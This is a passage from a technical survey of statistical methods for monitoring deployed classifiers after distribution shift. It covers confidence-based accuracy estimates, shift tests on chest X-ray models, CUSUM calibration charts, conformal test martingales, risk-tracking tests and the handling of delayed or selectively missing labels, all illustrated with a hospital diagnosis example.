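A shift test does not show whether the model has become worse. The simplest way to check is to use mean confidence as an estimate of accuracy. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this estimate is right on average if the model is calibrated on the new data. This follows from the definition of calibration. At each confidence level, a calibrated model's expected accuracy equals its confidence, so its expected accuracy over all cases equals its mean confidence.

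The same assumption gives a margin of error. If the cases are independent, the number of correct answers is a sum of yes-or-no events with different probabilities, and

standard deviation of accuracy = √(Σ s(i) × (1 − s(i))) / n

For 500 reports that all have a confidence of 0.8, the 95% interval is about ±3.5 percentage points. If half have a confidence of 0.6 and half have 1.0, it narrows to ±3.0 points, because only the reports at 0.6 are uncertain.

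In the three-label example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the estimated accuracy from 0.665 to 0.867, while the true accuracy stays at 0.665. With 1,000 cases, the interval around the higher estimate runs from 0.846 to 0.888, so the error can't be detected from the interval. A dashboard at the hospital that used this estimate would have shown the engineer's change as an improvement, so an unexplained rise in estimated accuracy deserves as much attention as a fall.

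The error of the estimate is the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which cannot exceed the ECE. Kivimäki and colleagues measured how strongly this error correlates with calibration error. They trained seven kinds of classifier on artificial data with two input variables, recalibrated them, and then raised the share of hard cases from 20% to 60% without changing the relation between inputs and labels. Across models and degrees of change, the correlation between the average error of the estimate and the calibration error was 0.98 in one scenario and 0.99 in the other.

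In the second scenario, the true boundary between the two labels was curved. The accuracy of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell from 92.0% to 87.0%, and the estimates from batches of 500 cases were off by 1.0 point on average. The accuracy of logistic regression, which can't fit a curved boundary, fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, and its estimates were off by 26.8 points. So the estimates failed where an alarm was most needed, even though recalibration had brought logistic regression's calibration error close to zero before the change.

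Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, try to repair the calibration first. They train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input x a probability h(x) of being new, each old labelled case receives the weight

w(x) = (number of old cases / number of new cases) × h(x) / (1 − h(x))

If there are equally many old and new cases, an old case that looks 75% likely to be new gets a weight of three. The method refits the calibration with these weights and then averages the corrected confidences. In tests on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models from United States census data, it gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) and AUROC.

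The weights would not have helped at the hospital, because the patients stayed the same and every weight would be about 1. The refit could still have helped, but only if the hospital had first run its old labelled reports through the changed software, because the old scores did not reflect the new temperature.

Another approach trains a second model to predict the first model's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses labelled data to choose a cut-off on the predicted error, then tracks the share of live cases above it. The second model only needs to separate large errors from small ones. In the paper's tests, it explained less than 30% of the variation in error, but in nearly all of them at most about a quarter of the cases it flagged were false discoveries. It found between 40% and 90% of the truly high-error cases. The alarm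 rule also limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period, even with daily testing. That guarantee holds only if the share of wrongly flagged cases is no higher in use than in the labelled data, and checking this requires new labels.

### Which alarms predict harm on chest X-rays

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested how far an alarm on unlabelled data indicates harm. They took two public neural networks for chest X-rays, each trained on a different collection of images, and applied both to a third collection. For each image, the networks gave separate probabilities that each of five findings was present, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The researchers altered the images in ten ways, including brightness, blur, rotation and a covered centre, each at three strengths, which gave 30 conditions for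 each network.

An MMD test compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. One version used the network's internal representation (the 1,024 numbers it computes just before its final layer, reduced to 64), and the other used the five logits. The representation test raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of network and condition, and the logit test in 52%. On unaltered images, both versions raised an alarm in one or two of every 30 tests, close to the intended 5%.

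Two controls help interpret the gap between 97% and 52%. In the first, Badea and colleagues changed the representation only in directions that don't affect the final layer's output. For example, if a final layer added two numbers, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would not change the output. All 18 outputs of each network stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places, so no prediction could become worse. The representation test still raised an alarm in all six trials, while the logit test raised none.

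In the second control, they raised all five logits by the same amount for every image. All the probabilities rose, because these networks compute each finding's probability separately. A softmax would have cancelled the change. The order of the patients did not change, so AUROC stayed exactly the same. The Brier score worsened by between 0.00004 and 0.00135, from about 0.056. The logit test detected three of the six shifts and the representation test detected five.

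However, the logit test is sometimes more sensitive than the representation test. When Badea and colleagues repeated the second control with two other networks, the logit test detected the four largest of the six shifts, while the representation test detected none.

They then tested how well each unlabelled signal predicted the actual harm, measured as the rise in Brier score. For each signal, they fitted a simple formula using nine kinds of alteration on one network, and tested it on the tenth kind on the other network. The shift in average probabilities predicted harm best, with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always predicting the average harm. Neither signal from the internal representation beat that baseline.

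The result depended on the measure of harm. The table gives each signal's prediction error divided by the baseline's error, so a value below 1 means the signal predicted better than the baseline.

| Signal | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | AUROC | F1 at a fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average probabilities | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Shift in average logits | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
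| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on the representation | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The shift in average probabilities is the best signal for the three measures that depend on calibration and the worst for the other two. Part of the reason is that when a calibrated probability moves from p to p′ while the true frequency stays at p, the expected Brier score rises by (p′ − p)². A move from 0.3 to 0.4, for example, adds 0.01. But if the true frequency also moves to 0.4, the probability is still calibrated and the shift is harmless. The altered images improved the ECE in 22 of the 60 combinations.

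The evidence has limits. On the full test set, the two networks had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. They kept the networks but limited their claims accordingly. The alterations were artificial, and only the Brier score analysis was a planned formal comparison. In the two additional networks, which had AUROCs of about 0.77, the representation again triggered more alarms than the logits (57 against 36 out of 60). The shift in average probabilities again predicted Brier harm best, but this time the representation signals also beat the baseline.

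For the hospital, the results support monitoring average probabilities if its users depend on calibration, but not treating every alarm as a sign that the classifier has got worse. The chest X-ray study by Kore and colleagues provides a similar reason for caution, since their test on real hospital data detected shifts that barely changed overall performance.

### A change that leaves every score the same

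In the three-label example at T = 1, every case gets the same scores. Suppose the true label changes from A to C for 22% of all cases, but their inputs look exactly as before. This could happen at a hospital if a new disease produces the same reports as an old one, or if doctors adopt a new definition of a diagnosis.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True shares of A, B, C | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.445, 0.245, 0.310 |
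| Mean confidence, and accuracy estimated from it | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Average set size | 2 | 2 |
| D for every label, and MMD | 0 | 0 |
| True accuracy | 0.665 | 0.445 |
| True coverage | 0.910 | 0.690 |

A fixed classifier computes its scores from the inputs alone. If the relation between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't, the scores and anything else a team can compute from the inputs also keep the same distribution. More unlabeled data or a better test therefore can't reveal the change. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls this kind of change impossible to detect without labels and credits the point to a 2010 paper by Žliobaitė.

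Often the inputs change as well, and then a test on the scores can raise a justified alarm. During a pneumonia epidemic, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, and more patients arrive with coughs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this mixture drift and counts it among the changes that a team can detect without labels. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), methods without labels rely on the two kinds of change happening together.

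Estimating accuracy requires a stronger assumption. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimates commonly depend on the relation between inputs and labels staying fixed. This assumption is often unrealistic. Kivimäki and colleagues used artificial data partly because that relation had changed in every dataset of a recent benchmark of shifts in real tabular data. If estimated accuracy stays at 80%, that is therefore weak evidence that actual accuracy is still 80%.

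### Drift as a predictor of coverage failures

In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) used small language models to test whether coverage fails mostly on unfamiliar inputs, which would let a team use unfamiliarity as a warning. They measured drift as the average distance between a new prompt and earlier ones, based on a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning. They counted a violation when a response's risk score exceeded the current threshold, and aimed for a violation rate of 10%. For MMLU exam questions, the risk score was one minus the probability of the correct answer. For RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, it was a toxicity rating of the model's continuation.

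| Prompts and model | Violation rate in the tenth of steps with most drift, minus the rate elsewhere | AUROC of drift for predicting violations |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +2.4 points | 0.51 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | −4.4 points | 0.43 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, Qwen2.5-0.5B | −2.7 points | 0.44 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the toxicity prompts, the most unfamiliar inputs had fewer violations. Opoku and Banahene decided beforehand to count a difference of 2 points on one real dataset as success. The MMLU result met that standard, but they advise against using drift as an alarm because the difference went in the opposite direction elsewhere.

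They suggest that similar prompts share a topic, and that topic is a weak indicator of risk. Their method also adjusted the threshold after every response, lowering the violation rate after a run of violations. This may have prevented some failures that drift could otherwise have predicted, so the result might differ for a fixed threshold like the hospital's.

### Disagreement between plausible models

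Disagreement-based monitoring looks for new inputs on which models that fit the training data about equally well give different answers. The training data don't settle the answer for these inputs. At least some of the models must be wrong, and the deployed model may be one of them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, presents a monitor called D3M based on this idea.

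1. Train the classifier with a final layer that produces a distribution over logits instead of a single set. Each draw from this distribution acts as an alternative model.
2. Take a random batch of held-out cases similar to the training data. For each alternative, apply softmax at a fixed temperature, draw a label at random in proportion to the scores, and record how often it differs from the main model's top label. Keep the highest disagreement rate among the alternatives.
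3. Repeat step 2 with many batches to learn the normal range of that highest rate.
4. Compute the same figure for a batch of live cases. Raise an alarm if it is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the normal range, which is the 95th percentile for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The monitor needs no labels and no access to the training data once it is running. Nguyen and colleagues compared its detection rates with those of BBSD on three changes that lower performance, using batches of only 10 to 50 cases.

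| Data | BBSD, 10 cases | D3M, 10 cases | BBSD, 50 cases | D3M, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 13% | 38% | 46% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected images | 7% | 40% | 12% | 74% |
| Camelyon17, tissue images | 16% | 89% | 87% | 99% |

The comparison favours D3M somewhat, because D3M's averages include only the runs in which it kept false alarms below the limit. Its results on the heart disease records varied widely between runs. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, detected more of the changes than D3M on those records (82%) and on CIFAR-10.1 with 50 cases (83%).

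Nguyen and colleagues also applied D3M to a model that predicts death within 14 days from Canadian hospital records. The patients changed over several years, but the model's performance barely fell. D3M did not flag the changes, while tests based on statistical distance flagged them heavily. In another experiment, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients over 85. Performance fell, and D3M detected the change more often as the share of older patients grew.

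Nguyen and colleagues claim a link between disagreement and worse performance only when the inputs cause the deterioration, so D3M can't detect a change in the labels alone. It is also a poor fit for the engineer's change, because its alarm responds only to a rise in disagreement. If sharpened logits reached the monitor, the alternatives would agree with the top label more often. In the three-label example, a label drawn from the scores differs from the top label 33.5% of the time at T = 1 and 13.3% at T = 0.5.

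## Monitoring calibration and coverage once labels arrive

Once a doctor confirms a diagnosis, the hospital can check whether the model's top label was right. It can also check whether the prediction set contained the true label, how far off the probabilities were, and what nonconformity score the true label had. These measures need no extra labels, but the hospital must have saved each report's scores when the model produced them.

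If the patient in the first table turns out to have a pulmonary embolism, the classifier's top prediction was wrong both before and after the engineer's change, so accuracy is the same. Someone checking the saved scores and lists would also see that the change raised the log loss and dropped the true diagnosis from the ward's list.

The metrics a team can compute depend on what its software saved. If it saved only the top label, the team can compute only accuracy. Saving the confidence also allows it to compute ECE, and saving the displayed list allows it to compute coverage. Computing the true label's nonconformity score requires the scores of all the labels. The log should also record the model version, the temperature and the threshold in force. Running old reports through the model later can't replace these records, because in April the hospital's software would give February's reports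 the scores it produces in April, not the ones it produced in February.

### Checking coverage in a fixed window

The simplest check takes the last n labelled cases and counts how many prediction sets contained the true label. If coverage is really 90%, then

standard error of measured coverage = √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

With 500 labels, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 85% is 3.7 standard errors below the 90% target. With 100 labels, the standard error is 3 points, and 85% is 1.7 standard errors below the target. A system with true coverage of 90% would measure 85% or lower in about 7% of samples of 100. The hospital needs about 250 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to 85% with a one-sided 5% test, and almost 1,500 for a fall to 88%.

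The draw of the calibration cases, which can leave long-run coverage slightly off target even if nothing changes, adds uncertainty of its own. For calibration sets of a reasonable size,

standard error including the calibration draw ≈ √(0.09 / new labels + 0.09 / calibration cases)

With 500 new labels and 1,000 calibration cases, the standard error is 1.6 points, so coverage of 85% is 3.0 standard errors below the target. With the 19 calibration cases in the earlier example, long-run coverage has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so coverage of 85% would be unremarkable no matter how many new labels the hospital collected.

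Whether to include this second term depends on what the hospital wants to know. If it wants to know whether doctors are getting the 90% coverage it promised them, the first formula is the right one, because a shortfall counts even if an unlucky calibration draw caused it. If it wants to know whether something has changed since launch, it needs the second term. It can also measure coverage in the first weeks of use and compare later months with that.

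Large calibration errors can take fewer labels to find. Suppose mean confidence over 100 labelled reports is 0.95 and 80 top labels are right. If the confidences were correct, the standard error of accuracy would be at most 2.2 points, so the 15-point gap is at least 6.9 standard errors. ECE is a poor measure in samples this small. If 100 reports with confidences near 0.8 fall into ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 0.10, because ECE averages the absolute gaps in the bins, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

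### What goes wrong when the check runs every day

Even with labels, a daily test at the 5% level raises about 18 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after 14 days. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of systems that use a language model to judge answers, tested streams of data in which nothing had changed. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A sequential test, which is designed for continuous checking, raised one on 3%.

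A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms, but testing each week separately wastes the evidence from earlier weeks. If the hospital gets 100 labels a week and divides its 5% false-alarm rate among 52 weekly tests, the cut-off rises from 1.6 to 3.1 standard errors. A fall to 85% coverage is only 1.7 standard errors in one week's labels, so most weeks would pass without an alarm. Over ten weeks of pooled labels, the same fall would be 5.3 standard errors. Sequential methods combine evidence across weeks and still limit false alarms.

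### A running chart for calibration

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a 1954 tool from industrial quality control, to forecasts of a yes-or-no event. The hospital could treat "the top label is right" as the event and the classifier's confidence as its predicted probability.

1. Choose a kind of miscalibration worth catching quickly, in terms of the calibration intercept a and slope b. For overconfidence, a = 0 and b = 0.5 is a reasonable choice.
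2. For each labelled case, turn the stated probability p into the probability g that the event would have under that miscalibration: log-odds of g = a + b × log-odds of p.
3. Compute W = ln(g / p) if the event happened and W = ln((1 − g) / (1 − p)) if it did not. W is positive when the miscalibrated version explains the outcome better.
4. Update the running total: S = max(0, previous S + W). The floor at zero stops a long good period from building up credit that would delay a later alarm.
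5. Raise an alarm when S passes a limit. To set the limit, simulate thousands of outcomes on the assumption that the stated probabilities are correct, and choose it so that each step has the same small chance of a false alarm.

For a report with a confidence of 0.84, g is 0.70. A correct top label lowers the total by 0.19, and an error raises it by 0.64. If 84% of such reports are right, the total tends to fall towards zero. After the engineer's change, only 61% of them are right, and the total rises by about 0.14 per report on average.

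In simulations with one case per step and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each step, Franck and colleagues' charts gave a false alarm after an average of 225 to 234 cases. When the true odds were half or double the stated odds, or the slope was 0.5 or 2, the charts raised an alarm after an average of 28 to 43 cases. The 0.5% setting would be impractical for a hospital that confirms 20 diagnoses a day, because it would give a false alarm roughly every 11 days.

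The image-classification test used a much stricter setting of 0.001%. Franck and colleagues trained a network to tell vehicles from animals on CIFAR-10 images, leaving out all birds and aeroplanes. They recalibrated its scores on 2,500 further images and then charted 7,500 more. The recalibration images and the first 3,500 charted images also excluded both classes, and the chart did not signal during those 3,500. From image 3,501 onwards, half the images were of birds or aeroplanes, and the chart signalled at image 3,533.

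That is fast, but the change was abrupt and large, and the new kinds of image probably lowered accuracy as well. The experiment therefore shows that the chart works, but doesn't show that it detects problems that monitoring accuracy would not. Detection also depends on which miscalibration the user chooses in step 1. Of four charts, the ones for overconfidence and for probabilities that are too low detected the change, while the ones for the opposite errors did not. Running all four covers more possibilities but raises the false-alarm rate.

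Recalibrating first was essential because the total rose from the start on the network's raw scores. For a version of the network trained on all ten kinds of image, the fitted slope was 0.17, so a raw score of 0.99 corresponded to a true probability of about 66%.

A second method separates the two calibration coefficients completely. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitors models that predict which mortgage borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, which changes the intercept but not necessarily the slope. Xu takes the month's number of early repayments as given and looks only at which loans they were. Suppose exactly one of two loans is repaid early, and the stated odds for the first are four times those for the second. The first loan will be the one repaid 80% of the time if the slope is 1, and 67% of the time if the slope is 0.5. The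 intercept multiplies both odds by the same factor, so it cancels.

Xu applied this to 1.3 million loans. In data from 2016 to 2025, the alarm for the overall level went off in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The test for a slope below the agreed minimum never went off for either model. A separate rule for detecting any change in the slope signaled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018.

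The same study gives a reason not to put much weight on monthly changes in AUROC. Xu kept each month's loans and number of early repayments, held the slope fixed, and redrew at random which loans were repaid early. For the retrained model, the random redrawing alone reproduced 78% of the variance in monthly AUROC from 2004 to 2015 and 70% from 2016 on, though both figures have wide intervals.

### Betting against exchangeability

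The methods so far test for a particular kind of miscalibration. A conformal test martingale tests for any departure from exchangeability that shows up in the nonconformity scores. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses it to decide when a model needs retraining.

1. When a label arrives, compute the true label's nonconformity score.
2. Find the conformal p-value, the share of all scores so far (including this one) that are at least as high, breaking ties at random. A small p-value means the case is unusually strange. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
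3. Start with an imaginary capital of 1 and bet against that even spread. At each step, multiply the capital by 1 + ε × (p − 0.5). With ε = −1 the bettor gains from small p-values, with ε = 1 from large ones, and ε = 0 means not betting. Vovk and colleagues divide the capital among all three and move a little between them at each step.
4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold c.

With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. Over an even spread the average factor is exactly 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality then gives the false-alarm bound:

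P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1 / c

A bettor who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt could stop on reaching 100. If the bettor reached 100 more than 1% of the time, the average final capital would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. Raising an alarm only when the capital reaches 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over the monitor's whole life, however often anyone checks it.

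This kind of monitor can detect a change that doesn't affect accuracy. In the three-label example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 reduces the true label's nonconformity score when the truth is A and raises it when the truth is B or C. Compared with old scores, the new scores have p-values of 1 for A, 0.09 for B and 0 for C. A bettor who puts everything on large p-values multiplies the capital by 1.5 in the 66.5% of cases where A is true and loses about half of it in the others. On average the capital reaches 100 after about 60 labels, while accuracy stays at 0.665.

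That bet wins because most true labels now look less strange than before, even though coverage has fallen, so its direction can be misleading. As with tests on unlabelled scores, the team has to investigate further to learn whether users are worse off, but with labels it can measure coverage directly.

How quickly a score raises an alarm doesn't show how relevant it is either. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines and then fed them red ones. With an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 55 red wines for the signed error of a neural network and 720 for the absolute error of another model. The distance to the nearest training example was the fastest score, at 29 wines, even though it doesn't use the rating or the prediction.

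Long quiet periods also cause difficulty, because the bettor slowly loses capital when nothing changes. In Vovk and colleagues' simulations, the median capital after a million steps was 10 to the power −1,720, too low for any realistic run of evidence to restore in useful time. One remedy is to measure growth since the capital's lowest point, as a CUSUM chart does. Another, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds up the growth since each earlier step. Both give a weaker guarantee, since a false alarm will eventually come, though the average time to one is at least c. It may also come early. With c set to a million, a quarter of the simulated Shiryaev–Roberts runs raised a false alarm within 320,000 steps.

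The signal can also fade after a change, because new scores join the pool that later scores are ranked against, and the changed behaviour eventually looks normal. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) describes a related weakness in monitors that adjust their own threshold to keep the alarm rate steady, because the threshold also adjusts to slow change.

Comparing every new score with a fixed reference set prevents the fading. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) found that an existing method of this kind had a median delay about nine times longer when the change came after 4,000 quiet cases. Their version holds part of the capital in reserve for bettors who start later, and it detected changes two to five times faster than earlier methods after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet cases. They tested it on scores that need no labels, but it accepts any single number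 per case, so a team could use the true label's nonconformity score.

### Allowing for mild changes in the inputs

A martingale also raises an alarm when the mix of patients changes harmlessly. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to prevent these false alarms by running two martingales side by side. One tracks only how far each input is from the nearest training case. When it signals a change, the main martingale starts to reweight the old calibration cases to resemble the new inputs, much as Białek and colleagues do when they estimate accuracy, and computes its p-values from the weighted cases. If the reweighting explains the new scores, the p-values stay evenly spread and no alarm follows.

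Prinster and colleagues changed the inputs in medical spending data in a way that did not lower coverage below its 90% target. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. They also tested three levels of brightening on CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level, which left more than half the images unaltered. WATCH raised one only at the strongest level, which left 30% unaltered.

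After the engineer's change, the weights would again stay near 1, so WATCH would behave like an ordinary martingale.

Besides good weights, the false-alarm guarantee requires that a new case not depend on the order of the values before it, though it may depend on which values they were. The first four versions of the paper left out this condition. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, and they showed by a counterexample that the original theorem was wrong without some restriction of this kind. The condition holds in the setting of their experiments, so those results stand.

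### A calibration monitor against standard drift detectors

Software libraries for streaming data offer older detectors, and many teams will try these first. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate climbs well above its lowest level so far. HDDM compares the average of recent errors with earlier ones. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and drops the older part when its average differs from that of the newer part. If a team feeds these detectors a 1 for each wrong top label and a 0 for each right one, they still monitor only accuracy, though with better statistics. The engineer's change would not alter those ones and zeros, so the detectors could not detect it.

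*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) compares seven such detectors with PITMonitor, which tracks calibration. PITMonitor uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the model gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If a model is calibrated, its PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor tests for a change in their distribution, whatever it was at the start, so a model that has always been overconfident in the same way causes no alarm.

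The experiment was a regression task on synthetic data. Each of the 10,000 streams had 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. In the "local" scenario, the change began in part of the input space and spread in three stages.

| Detector | False alarms | Abrupt change: detected, mean delay | Local change: detected, mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 cases | 96.2%, 1,919 cases |
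| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 cases | 99.1%, 115 cases |
| HDDM (version A) | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 cases | 52.5%, 2,032 cases |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 cases | 22.0%, 2,050 cases |

The other four detectors raised false alarms on more than 90% of streams. Farran ran all seven with their default settings, so tuning might have reduced false alarms for some of the four.

ADWIN beat PITMonitor, the calibration monitor, on every measure. Each detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm, but ADWIN was much quicker. This result counts less against PITMonitor because the changes in these streams altered the relation between inputs and outcomes, which also increased the errors. Farran did not test the case that matters most here, a change in calibration at constant accuracy. ADWIN also lacks PITMonitor's guarantee, which limits false alarms to 5% over a stream of any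 length.

Another limit of PITMonitor is that it raises an alarm when calibration improves as well as when it worsens. Its signal fades as changed cases join the comparison pool, and it detects a change more slowly after a long stable period. It also needs outcomes with a natural order, which diagnoses don't have, so the hospital would have to replace the PIT with something else, such as the true label's nonconformity score.

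### Choosing which harm to test for

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object to alarms that respond to any change. In one simulation, they changed the mix of labels slowly, once within a harmless range and once within a range where accuracy dropped a lot. Conformal martingales behaved much the same in both cases. In another simulation, the data were bad from the first day and stayed equally bad. The martingales never grew, because the live cases were exchangeable with one another.

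Their alternative starts from a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the outcome was in one case. The average loss is the risk.

1. Choose the loss and a tolerance, such as 0.05.
2. From labelled cases collected before launch, compute an upper confidence bound on the original risk.
3. After each new label, compute a lower confidence bound on the average risk since launch. The bound must hold at all times together, so that checking it after every case does not inflate the false alarms.
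4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The loss determines what the test can detect. In the three-label example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 while keeping the old threshold has these effects.

| Loss for one case | Risk at T = 1 | Risk at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification: 1 if the top label is wrong, otherwise 0 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Brier score of the top label: (confidence − 1)² if it is right, confidence² if it is wrong | 0.223 | 0.264 |
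| Miscoverage: 1 if the set omits the true label, otherwise 0 | 0.090 | 0.335 |

A test on miscoverage would detect this change quickly, but a test on misclassification would never detect it, however many labels it had. A test on the Brier score with a tolerance of 0.05 would also miss it, because the risk rises by only 0.041, although that is a relative increase of 18%, caused by confidence that is 20 points too high. A tolerance that suits accuracy can be far too loose for the Brier score. Podkopaev and Ramdas also offer a version with a relative tolerance. The method cannot be used with log loss, because log loss has no upper limit.

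One experiment measured miscoverage on CIFAR-10 images with three levels of artificial fog. Coverage was allowed to fall 5 points below its 90% target, and only the thickest fog did consistent harm. In a test on handwritten digits with misclassification as the loss, moving the digit within the image did the most damage, though to a person it looks like the mildest alteration.

The risk test can take longer to raise an alarm because it checks for something narrower. Prinster and colleagues compared it with WATCH on three regression datasets where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, using miscoverage as the test's loss and a tolerance of zero. WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, and the risk test needed 537, 603 and 803. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as WATCH. A team that wants early warning could reasonably choose WATCH or an ordinary martingale, and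 one that wants alarms only for real harm could reasonably choose the risk test.

Averaging over all cases since launch also delays detection. Suppose miscoverage is 10% for the first 5,000 cases and then doubles to 20%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average must pass 15% to trigger an alarm, which takes another 5,000 cases even before any allowance for chance. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm from any of them. As with the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions of the martingale, the guarantee then covers only the average time to a false alarm.

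### Adding guessed labels to a few true ones

Few hospitals can confirm every diagnosis. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the risk test to a small number of true labels and a larger number that another model has guessed. In its simplest form,

estimated risk = risk on unlabelled cases, using guesses + (true risk − risk using guesses, both on labelled cases)

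Suppose a second model guesses the diagnoses for 1,500 reports, and by its guesses the classifier is wrong on 14% of them. On another 100 reports with confirmed diagnoses, the guesses give an error rate of 15%, but the actual rate is 20%. The guesses underestimate the error rate by 5 points there, so we add 5 points to the 14% and estimate 19%. Because the confirmed diagnoses correct the bias, the false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the guesses are, and better guesses only make the estimate more precise.

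Zhang and colleagues found a modest gain in their experiments. They added increasing noise to CIFAR-10 images and gave their test one true label and 15 guessed labels per step. The error rate passed its limit at step 600. Their test raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A test using no true labels never raised one. When they used the Brier score as the loss and the deployed model's top labels as the guesses, the first two tests raised alarms at about steps 760 and 790, respectively. All these tests allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, so stricter settings would delay the alarms.

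### Late labels and missing labels

Each of these methods assumes that the labelled cases are current and representative. When they aren't, estimates of accuracy are as unreliable as estimates of calibration and coverage.

Fraud labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a monitor that raises an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, falls by more than 5%. The monitor raised the alarm soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, several steps later when they were a week late, and not at all within the five simulated weeks when they were a month late. Estimating accuracy from the classifier's confidence while waiting for labels is risky because drift tends to break the calibration that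 the estimate depends on, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes label delays that only make measured performance out of date from those that can bias it. Measured performance is only out of date if neither the delay nor the choice of cases that get labels depends on the model or the true label. Suppose half the patients have pulmonary embolisms and half have pneumonia, and coverage is 80% for embolisms and 95% for pneumonia, or 87.5% overall. If scans confirm embolisms within a day and pneumonia takes weeks, four-fifths of the newest labels may be embolisms. Measured coverage is then 83%, and the hospital may investigate a drop in coverage that never happened. It can avoid this by comparing each month's results as they stood after the same wait, for instance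 60 days.

Some labels never arrive because an earlier decision determined who got tested. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that this is common in medicine, where tests depend on the patient's characteristics, the doctor's judgement and the resources available. The model can also cause labels to go missing. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated a model whose use affects which patients get labels. The easiest cases lost their labels most often, and the model's apparent ability to rank patients fell by up to 20%, which might lead a team to scrap a model that was working.

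The proposed remedy is to choose some of the cases to label at random and weight each label by the inverse of its probability of being collected. Suppose the hospital confirms the diagnosis for every report that goes to the second reader and for a random tenth of the others. The engineer's change reduces the share of reports below the 0.8 cut-off from 60% to 35%.

| Out of 1,000 reports | February | April |
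|---|---|---|
| Second reader's reports, all labelled | 600, of which 420 right | 350, of which 220 right |
| Accuracy on those alone | 70% | 63% |
| Random tenth of the rest | 40, of which 38 right | 65, of which 58 right |
| Weighted accuracy | (420 + 10 × 38) / 1,000 = 80% | (220 + 10 × 58) / 1,000 = 80% |

The model gets the same answers right and wrong as before, and only the choice of reports has changed. Without the random tenth, the hospital would conclude that the model had become less accurate. The same weights correct coverage, the Brier score and the calibration gap.

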